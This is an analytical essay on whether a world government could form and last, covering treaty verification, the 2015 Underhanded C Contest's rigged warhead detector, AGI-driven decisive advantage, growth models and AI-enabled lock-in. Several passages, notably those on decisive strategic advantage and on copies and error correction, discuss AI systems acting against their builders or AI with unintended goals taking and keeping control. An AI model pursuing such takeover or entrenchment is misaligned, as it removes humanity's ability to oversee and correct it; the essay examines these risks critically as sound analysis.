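Better inspections would help with private information and make broken promises easier to detect. Assadi suggests that states might one day use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could perhaps prove that its weapons would survive an attack without revealing where they were. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could let leaders prove their resolve. Assadi is not confident that technology will favour openness, because it might improve deception just as much.

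Inspections would also have to become more thorough as disarmament went on. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when two countries have 5,000 each, but if both are supposed to have none, a country with ten hidden warheads could dictate terms to the other.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest gives a reason for caution. The contest challenges people to write code in the C programming language that looks harmless to expert judges but secretly misbehaves. That year the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament group, on a scenario in which two countries inspect the warheads each plans to dismantle. A detector compares each object with a trusted sample. To protect secrets, its software reports only a "yes" or "no" on whether the object is similar enough to count as a warhead.

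Contestants had to write software that would work properly in testing but later accept fakes. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country using this trick could get credit for dismantling fakes and keep its real weapons.

The contest shows that a few lines of hostile code can get past expert readers. It doesn't show how often such code would get past a determined government with months to test the equipment. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites, notes that the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

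Deposits are a more direct answer to the commitment problem. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums with a third party and lose the money if they break the treaty. Assadi thinks the same could work for peace treaties. In the example above, the first country gains 30 by making a new demand, so a deposit of more than 30 would remove the temptation.

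Deposits held in escrow could work well for a border dispute or a limit on emissions. They are much less promising when control of the world is at stake, because no deposit would be large enough and the winner might be able to take the money back anyway. The escrow holder must also be out of reach of both sides. Cryptographic services can already hold money without a bank, but for now their main users are criminals, such as ransomware gangs.

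Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", robots that rival states would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in them, the same problem that the contest exposed. The robots would also have to be strong enough to defeat a great power in order to hold it to its promises, but if they could defeat every state, they would be close to a world authority themselves. States would then have to decide in advance who could change the robots' instructions, which is much the same decision they would face in writing a constitution for a world government.

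Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi thinks this is less certain than they suggest. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to read and modify as our brains are for us.

Agreement would also be easier if there were less to fight over. As people get richer, each extra dollar usually matters less to them, so they have less reason to risk what they have. Some political disagreements may turn out to be about facts, and better evidence could settle those. But these changes would help less with disputes over security or status, in which one country's gain is often another's loss.

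### Coordination without a government

States that cannot agree to form a world government might still restrain competition by cooperating as independent powers. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several prominent theories of international relations, humanity will probably come under a "world system of governance" unless it dies out first. It defines such a system broadly as global institutions, norms and structures for settling disputes. This forecast is weaker than Wendt's because the system need not have a monopoly on force.

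The obstacle to such cooperation is often a collective action problem, in which an actor gets all the benefit of doing something but suffers only part of the harm. Overfishing is a standard example. The ecologist Garrett Hardin thought only the state could solve these problems, either by managing the shared resource or by enforcing private property. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had solved them on their own, including Swiss and Japanese farmers who shared common land and Spanish and Filipino farmers who shared scarce water.

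The fishery at Alanya worked because the rules were fair and easy to check. The daily rotation gave everyone a turn at the best sites, and the person entitled to a site would soon catch anyone else using it. But the fishers also had a protection that countries lack, since the Turkish state would presumably have stepped in if a fisher had armed a boat and seized the whole bay.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better parallel because its members are sovereign states. It survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The other members had time to respond because a few years of extra emissions did limited damage and gave China no power over them. Industry had also developed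 substitutes for most uses, so complying was fairly cheap.

Secret weapons programmes differ in both respects. A few years of undetected cheating could give one state a lead that the others could not reverse, and a state that gives up a powerful weapon may have no substitute for it.

Military cooperation is still possible. The world has over 80 per cent fewer nuclear warheads than in 1986, mostly because of cuts by Washington and Moscow. But both kept enough to destroy each other, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. States can probably coordinate to limit particular weapons and industries without a world government. But to prevent an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, they would have to control every practice that gave a large enough advantage, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They would need a standing body to identify these practices and enough force to make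 a great power stop, and this arrangement would be very like Wendt's minimal world state.

### Agreements on AI in 2026

Advanced AI is a current test of whether rival powers can make such commitments. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's obstacles, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country that expected AI to give its rival lasting superiority would be in the same position as the second country in the example above. It might prefer to act while it still could, whatever its rival promised.

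In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

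On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

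None of these measures transfers coercive power to an international body. The incident channel could help the two governments share private information, for example by letting one explain that an attack by its AI systems was an accident, but it binds neither of them. Even if the White House accord became law, it would give the US government more power over American companies without giving anyone power over that government. Outside evaluators could be a first step towards international inspection, but only if the United States and China let each other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into their leading laboratories. Even then, inspectors could only report a violation, and someone would still need the power to make either country stop.

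## World authority through a technological lead

A country far enough ahead of the rest could restrain them without any agreement. In a 2014 book, Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. In the usual scenario, an early breakthrough lets one actor invent or grow faster than everyone else. Once strong enough, that actor stops its rivals from catching up, especially in the technologies Bostrom describes as essential for its security.

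The actor could be a state, a company or, as Assadi notes, an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who built it.

### From the first AGI to a world government

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is in Assadi's definition AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from a research group that studies advanced AI, explains how the first organisation to build AGI could become a de facto world government without setting out to. The argument has four steps:

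1. The builders decide whose instructions the AGI follows. By default, the project's governing board has the final say over this system and any that it goes on to build.
2. The AGI improves AI faster than people could, and each improvement speeds up the next. If this "intelligence explosion" is large enough, it leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.
3. The project uses superintelligence to automate nearly the whole economy, build up an army and disarm other powers. It stops anyone else from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force.
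4. The project now decides what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its AI models, but nobody could make it do so.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves during the explosion, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Slow improvement would give other governments time to react, a brief explosion would leave only a modest lead, and reliance on foreign factories would give their owners influence over the project. Forethought thinks nobody knows how any of the three would turn out, and that the evidence does not rule out rapid, sustained improvement by a project that needs little outside help.

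The third step is the weakest. Disarming a nuclear power takes much more than designing better software, and Forethought lists what a superintelligence might do without showing how it would do it. Forethought admits that these examples are speculative.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and could take it over. No higher power could take over a national project, so other countries would have to threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts for making chips, to make it share its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A consortium of governments, the most cooperative of the three arrangements, would also be the best placed to rule everyone else, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer outside powers to oppose it.

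Forethought still prefers a consortium of democracies, since the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. It suggests a temporary charter, like the one that first governed the satellite organisation Intelsat. It also suggests fixed voting weights, because if votes followed population, a country might seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

If such a consortium gained control of all the world's armed force, it would immediately be a singleton. It would be a world state in Wendt's sense only if the people outside it came to accept its rule.

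### Could one project keep its lead to itself?

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for AI that improves itself very quickly.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart as the closest real case. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over any industry. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights,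 which usually come from a large community rather than one team.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead. The gap tends to be large when past wins help a competitor win again, when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when a competitor can seize a resource and defend it easily. It tends to be small when competitors need one another's products, share standards or can copy leaked information. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the gaps between winners and losers were much smaller in the transitions to farming and industry. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

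Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world while Engelbart's invention of the mouse gave him no such power. The mouse made his team's work easier without making its members much cleverer, whereas an AI that designs a better AI improves the designer itself. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

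### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Assadi suggests that the next acceleration in growth could take a country from about 15 per cent of world output to, say, 95 per cent. The time required depends on the ratio of the country's output to everyone else's. At 15 per cent the ratio is 15/85, or 0.18, and at 95 per cent it is 95/5, or 19. The ratio must therefore grow about 108 times. If g is the difference between the two growth rates, the time required is:

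t = ln(108) / g

| Extra growth a year (continuous rates) | Time from 15 to 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 156 years |
| 20 percentage points | 23 years |
| 100 percentage points | Under 5 years |

Assadi mentions that a coalition could also win by growing at ordinary modern rates while its rivals stagnated. A gap of 3 percentage points in annual growth would be fairly typical in that case, and the rivals would have a century and a half to recover. Even large gains from AI may not shorten that time by much. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If only one country got that benefit, it would still need 123 years to win.

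Assadi's precedent is the industrial revolution, which he says raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. The best-known historical estimates, by the economist Angus Maddison, put that share at 1.1 per cent in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870, after which it fell. Including India would bring the 1870 figure above 20 per cent, but Britain gained India's output through conquest rather than economic growth.

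Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the rise in Britain's share at eightfold, which fits Maddison's figures only if the count starts in 1500, long before the industrial revolution. The choice of years makes a large difference to what a repeat of the British experience would achieve:

| Rise in Britain's share | Growth in Britain's ratio to the rest | A repeat starting from 15 per cent | A repeat starting from 25 per cent |
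|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 per cent (Assadi) | 17 times | 76 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 1.1 to 9 per cent (1500 to 1870) | 9 times | 61 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 2.9 to 9 per cent (1700 to 1870) | 3 times | 37 per cent | 52 per cent |

Even on Assadi's figures, Britain's growth exceeded the rest of the world's by only about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1700 and 1870. At that rate, a country would need more than 600 years to raise its share of world output from 15 to 95 per cent. One country could outgrow the world within a few decades only if AI raised growth much more than steam power did.

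Forethought thinks it might. AGI would let a country turn output into more labour, in the form of computers and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger, so the largest economy would keep pulling ahead. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much, as Forethought acknowledges. Its simple model is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose two countries that do not trade start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and initially grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year. The larger country's share rises to 69 per cent after 20 years, 86 per cent after 30 and 98 per cent after 33. In the equation, its output becomes infinite a few months later. Real growth would have to slow before then, so the result depends on whether the leader's rivals become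 insignificant before it reaches physical limits.

Trade makes this harder. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. But a bloc's members might hesitate to exclude outsiders, because a majority of the bloc could later exclude the minority. This risk is smaller for a single country, since its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

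Forethought's main reason for doubt is that technology leaks, so followers can copy what the leader had to discover. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also pay to use a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by having their AI run factories in places like Germany. The new machines would then be there too.

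To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks that effort might come from a small group that had seized power in a coup, or from an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

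A company would have a harder task. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, while everyone else owns $400 trillion. The company would pass the rest of the world in nine months if its capital doubled every month, but would need nearly nine years if it doubled every year, Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AGI. Forethought later said faster doubling was more plausible, but the company would still have to keep its monopoly and avoid being taken over by its government.

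### When a head start grows

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled the competition in more detail. In the model, a leading and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Technology also spreads to the follower, which tends to close the gap. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months.

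In about half the runs, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, close to the 108-fold change in the calculation above. The blocs converged in only about a fifth of runs. Even with a three-month head start, about 40 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for how strongly a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, so they are not probabilities. About five eighths of that range is positive, meaning that the lead grows by itself. He drew values evenly from the range, so around 2,500 runs should have had a self-reinforcing lead, and 1,942 of them reached the hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 did. The length of the head start mattered much less than whether AI progress was self-reinforcing.

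Whether a follower could recover also depended on whether AI progress was self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader had five times its income and then severely restricted the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. This prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but only 12 per cent when it was. The model leaves out alliances, war and the possibility that people lose control of the AI.

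### Nuclear weapons and chip suppliers

Even a country with 95 per cent of world output might not be able to conquer the rest. Assadi notes that a coalition with the other 5 per cent could have considerable leverage if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery.

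A rich attacker would need an almost perfect defence. Suppose a small state can launch 200 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the failures are independent, at least one warhead still has an 87 per cent chance of getting through. Raising the success rate to 99.9 per cent reduces this to 18 per cent. The attacker also could not be sure of its success rate, because it would never have tested the system in a real nuclear war.

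But a defence against nuclear missiles may become possible. Assadi suggests that if one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer the world even without a large economic lead. A superintelligence might also find hidden submarines or disable missiles before launch. If it could do neither, the leading country might dominate the world economy, but its nuclear-armed rivals would keep their own forces, and there would be no world government.

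Rivals that expect to lose their nuclear deterrent might act early because of Fearon's commitment problem. Forethought fears that outsiders would steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack the leading project. It recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, but the commitment problem would make those assurances hard to believe.

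Countries that make essential parts for chips could pressure the leader without going to war. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, and Forethought points out that the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print them. Sytsma cites estimates that a new chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. If the leader needed more chips to stay ahead, its suppliers could hold it back for years. But if better software on existing chips were enough for an intelligence explosion, an embargo on new chips might come too late.

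### How long AI leads have lasted

So far, no developer has kept a clear lead in AI for long. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 tests into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen other models had led it, for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days.

These figures make leadership look slightly less stable than it was. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if the increase is within the margin of error or the new leader comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months.

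The race was still close in late 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on Epoch AI's index, with Google just behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But in late November, users who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

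National leads in AI have been more stable than company leads. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lead has usually passed from one American company to another, so frequent changes at the top are better evidence against one company taking over than against one country doing so.

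Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best models overall between January and May 2026, or six months on a stricter test. They warned that the true gap may be larger, because open models do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that most of it used private test material, the lead of closed models over open ones grew from 3 points to 12.

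The evidence so far fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have similarly capable models, and others soon copy their advances. But people have directed most of the research behind these models, and the dispute is about what happens once AI can do that research itself. The same delay between leader and follower could then matter far more. If the follower stays seven months behind, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable when AI capability doubles every year, and 128 times as capable when it doubles every month.

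Assadi points out that several countries might go through this acceleration at nearly the same time, but if capability were doubling every month, even a small gap in timing might leave one country well ahead. Reproducing the leader's methods could also become too slow to help, because a method that took a rival three months to reproduce would be out of date by then. Theft would still work, since stealing the newest model's weights would give a rival the benefit of all the research behind it at once.

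Rapid improvement would also have to end at some point. If the follower was still seven months behind when the leader's AI stopped improving, it would catch up seven months later unless the leader stopped it first. The leader's government would have to decide within those months whether to disarm a nuclear-armed rival with weapons untested in war.

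## Whether a world authority would form in the end, and how long it would last

Treaty talks can fail, and a government with a technological lead may lose that lead before daring to use it. People who think a world authority is inevitable can reply that there will be other opportunities, and that if humanity lasts another million years, there will be many of them even for an unlikely event. This argument works only if the chance of unification in each period does not shrink too fast over time.

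### Given enough time

Suppose that no world authority exists yet, and that there is a small chance each year that one will form. Statisticians call this yearly chance the hazard. The probability that an authority never forms is then:

P(never) = exp(−total hazard)

The probability that a world authority never forms, P(never), is e^(−x), where e is about 2.718 and x is the total hazard, the sum of the yearly chances over the whole future. If the chance is 0.001 every year forever, the total hazard grows without limit and P(never) falls to zero. The chance that no authority has formed is 37 per cent after 1,000 years and less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

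Suppose the annual chance starts at 0.001 and shrinks with a time constant of 500 years, falling to about 37 per cent of its previous value every 500 years. The total hazard is then 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, and P(never) is exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A world authority would probably never form, even though it would remain possible in every future year.

An authority would still be certain to form eventually if the yearly chance shrank slowly enough. For example, a chance of 1/(1,000 + t) in year t also starts at 0.001 and approaches zero, but the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. In this case, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that no authority had formed after 9,000 years.

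Nobody knows which of these curves is closest to the truth. Better communications and administration could raise the chance of a world state forming over time, while weapons that favour defenders could lower it. A world state has been feasible for perhaps 160 years, which is far too short to tell a constant chance from one that is slowly falling.

The argument from endless time also supports other outcomes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) observe that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering some very stable state, it will eventually enter one. That state could also be a permanently divided world, and they give the example of many independent groups settling space in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently impossible. If the yearly chance of permanent union is 0.001 and that of permanent division is 0.002, union comes first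 one time in three.

Extinction could also come first. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to 84 per cent over 1,000 years. The table gives the chance that a world authority ever forms under different assumptions, treating extinction and irreversible collapse alike as the end of the matter:

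| Yearly chance of formation | No risk of extinction | Risk of 1 in 60 a century | Risk of 1 in 6 a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.001 | 100% | 86% | 35% |
| Starts at 0.001, time constant of 500 years | 39% | 37% | 22% |

Jebari and Adler argue that global governance would reduce the risk by making great-power wars and arms races less likely and by stopping countries from leaving shared problems to others. They may be right, but humanity would have to survive without most of that protection until the authority formed.

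### Forming and lasting

World authorities might also form and break up repeatedly. If one forms at rate a whenever there is none, and dissolves at rate b, the long-run share of time under a world authority is:

Share = a / (a + b)

Suppose the average wait for an authority is 1,000 years and the average authority lasts 200, so that a is 0.001 and b is 0.005. Each cycle then takes 1,200 years on average, and the world spends one sixth of that time under one authority. Starting from a divided world, there is a 63 per cent chance that an authority will form within 1,000 years, but only a 17 per cent chance that one will exist when the 1,000 years end.

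A lifespan of 200 years is a generous assumption by historical standards, since Taagepera's major states lasted a median of 130 years. The world would follow roughly this pattern if Hanson is right that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find gentler ways to adapt than mass death and fragmentation. Even a much longer-lived world government might not make unity the normal condition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite predictions that complex life on Earth has one to two billion years left, so Assadi's million-year government would last at most a thousandth of that time.

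Unification is the endpoint of history only if some authority is permanent. The formula for P(never) also gives the chance that an authority never dissolves. If its yearly chance of dissolving starts at 0.005 and shrinks with a time constant of 100 years, the total hazard is again 0.5, and the authority has a 61 per cent chance of lasting forever. So an authority would not need to be very secure when it began. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that one able to last a few decades could use that time to make itself stable for centuries, then use those centuries to make itself stable for even longer.

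Even if most authorities failed, one might eventually last. Suppose only one in twenty becomes permanent, while the others last 200 years and the gaps between them average 1,000 years. A permanent union would then take about 24,000 years to form. At Ord's rate of risk, humanity would almost certainly be extinct long before then. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether authorities become less likely to collapse as they age.

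### A tyranny without neighbours

The worst governments of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union became much less brutal after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping had largely abandoned Maoism within a few years of Mao's death. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by accident. He notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable.

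War destroyed the Nazi regime, but Caplan argues that the Soviet and Maoist systems ended because of succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and power then passed to people less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to preserve the system. He doesn't think economic failure explains why the systems ended, because both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions. Later leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

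A totalitarian state could keep its officials from comparing it with better countries by cutting itself off, as communist Albania did. But it would then miss out on foreign ideas, and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove its rulers at little risk. A totalitarian world state would have no better country for its officials to look at, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, because a rule against all change is easier for officials to follow than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

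He expects better surveillance to make less difference, because the main danger came from secret sceptics inside the party rather than open dissidents. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify such people, and life extension might mean that a leader never needed a successor. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing, though Stalin and Mao did not.

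Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one.

These figures fit awkwardly with the rest of his chapter. If a single country brings a 25 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, an overall figure of 5 per cent implies that the chance of a single country is no more than about 20 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. Perhaps he means a world government that would keep separate countries.

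In either case, he expects a world government to begin democratically and perhaps decay later, because he doubts that the first country with a breakthrough in something like AI could keep it to itself long enough to rule the world. If the government did decay, its people would have nowhere else to go. One of the Cato Institute's main objections to world government of any kind is that people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet".

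But the argument from missing neighbours has some weaknesses. Officials could still compare their world with its freer past, unless the regime falsified history. Foreign enemies can also help a tyranny. Caplan himself cites the three empires in George Orwell's *1984*, whose wars with one another keep their people loyal. When he summarised his argument on the blog Econlib (2005), a reader objected that a world despot would have no foreign threat, the usual excuse for emergency powers. And North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, though it has a far richer neighbour whose people speak the same language. Outside comparison does not always bring down a regime, so a world government may gain less security from its absence than Caplan suggests.

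### Copies and error correction

Caplan argues that totalitarian states fail because they depend on people who may stop believing in them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove this dependence. An institution could store its goals in AI systems, use those systems for all its essential work, and have them defend it. They claim this would be feasible, but say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

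Storing the goals is the easiest part. Written laws are a poor record of what lawmakers would have thought about new technology, whereas an AGI could learn an institution's aims in detail and apply them to cases its founders never imagined. Copying protects the stored program from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three copies cuts the chance of error to about 1 in 3,400, and using five copies cuts it to about 1 in 100,000. The copies must fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them in different places in case an earthquake or meteorite destroyed a site. It would also have to check and repair them regularly before errors built up.

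Making sure that the systems keep pursuing the goals is harder, because an AGI's values might change as it learns from experience. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and have them vote. It could also test its working systems in simulated emergencies and reset them frequently. If a line of thought reliably changed the systems' values, a cautious institution could ban it, or in the extreme case stop philosophy or new technology altogether.

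The institution could defend itself only if it had military and economic dominance from the start. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But they expect computing to become far cheaper, and doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

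Natural disasters would be a smaller threat. Ord puts the risk that they will destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate, civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them for a million years. Machines could do better than people, for example by running on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact blocked out the sun.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident about storage and defence, but less confident that the AI systems would stay loyal. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its builders intend. If nobody ever learns how, the three think AI systems with other goals will probably end up in control. Those systems could use the same storage and defence methods to stay there.

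Voting among copies can remove random errors but not errors that all the copies share, and copies of a single program will share many. One misleading argument or piece of hostile code might work on all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise part of this problem, since their main uncertainty about defence is whether a centralised world would be more exposed to hacking.

None of this requires the institution to be a tyranny. Its founders could fix only the rule that people decide things by voting, and leave everything else open to change.

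### Empire costs and rot

Robin Hanson agrees that a harmful world government might be hard to remove, because no outside power could threaten it. But in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that people will try a stronger world government soon and that the attempt will probably end badly. He thinks large organisations have extra costs, or "empire costs", and that a world government would suffer from them more than most. He expects it to promise more than it could deliver and make people visibly worse off. Like Turchin and Gavrilets, he expects the lack of a foreign threat to weaken people's loyalty, and he thinks the government would probably underestimate how serious their complaints were.

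If a first attempt at world government failed, Hanson expects that many people would vow "never again", which would lower the chance of a second attempt in the earlier formula. But he thinks a later, better-designed attempt would be more likely to last, so supporters of world government should work on improving institutions before trying to create one.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson considers what might happen to a world government that survived its early years. Some systems improve with time, while others decay. Life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms grow old and die. Industries with many competing firms tend to keep innovating, while those with only a few innovate much less. Large computer programs decay because each change makes more of their parts depend on one another, so the next change is harder. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a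 while, as the emperor Justinian's lawyers did with Roman law, but they usually end up replacing the program with a new one.

Hanson leaves open which kind of system a world government would resemble. He suggests that a simple government made of fairly independent parts might decay more slowly.

Not all of his examples imply that a decaying system soon ends. He notes that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die than young ones. The post also links to a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that the risk of a state's ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Neither firms nor states seem to get steadily safer with age, as they would need to for any to last forever. However, all of these firms and states had rivals and depended on human beings.

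A company can also replace an old program fairly safely, because it can keep the old one running while it writes another. A world with one government would have no other government to rely on if that one failed before it could be replaced. *Planet in Peril*, a book that favours a global federal government, warns that its legislature might become gridlocked, or that one group of nations might seize control of it and cause a planetary civil war.

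In two posts from 2025, Hanson worries about the opposite danger, a world government that works too well. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing type "probably wouldn't last long", because such governments get less competent as they grow and would face strong resistance. Futarchy, which Hanson invented, might overcome these problems. In this system, people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would best achieve them. If people set it the goals of lasting as long as possible and keeping residents happy in the meantime, it might be very good at stopping rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

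*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that more competent government would make places with good goals much more successful and make places with bad goals fail faster. Hanson thinks these differences would be useful in the long run, after a painful transition. But that holds only if there are several governments. Under a world government, a single bad choice could make everyone suffer, and no other government would be left to do better.

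Futarchy is largely untested in government, so its ability to run the world is speculative. But the posts show that Hanson's forecast of decay depends on the tools governments have. Better tools could greatly lower the risk of collapse, whether or not they made the government kinder.

### Do governments need rivals?

A world authority would have no rivals to punish its failures, so it could become much less competent than any present government and still survive. Caplan stresses that it could survive being bad, while Hanson stresses that it would become bad. They agree more than their conclusions suggest, and a bad, long-lived authority would fit both accounts.

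A world authority might become too weak to survive even without rivals. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online conversation, one participant argues that large organisations without competitors get worse until they can barely function, and that two crises at once can then destroy them. For example, if a plague and a crop failure each struck independently in one year out of twenty, both would strike in the same year about once every 400 years, so an authority that could cope with only one of them at a time would last about 400 years on average.

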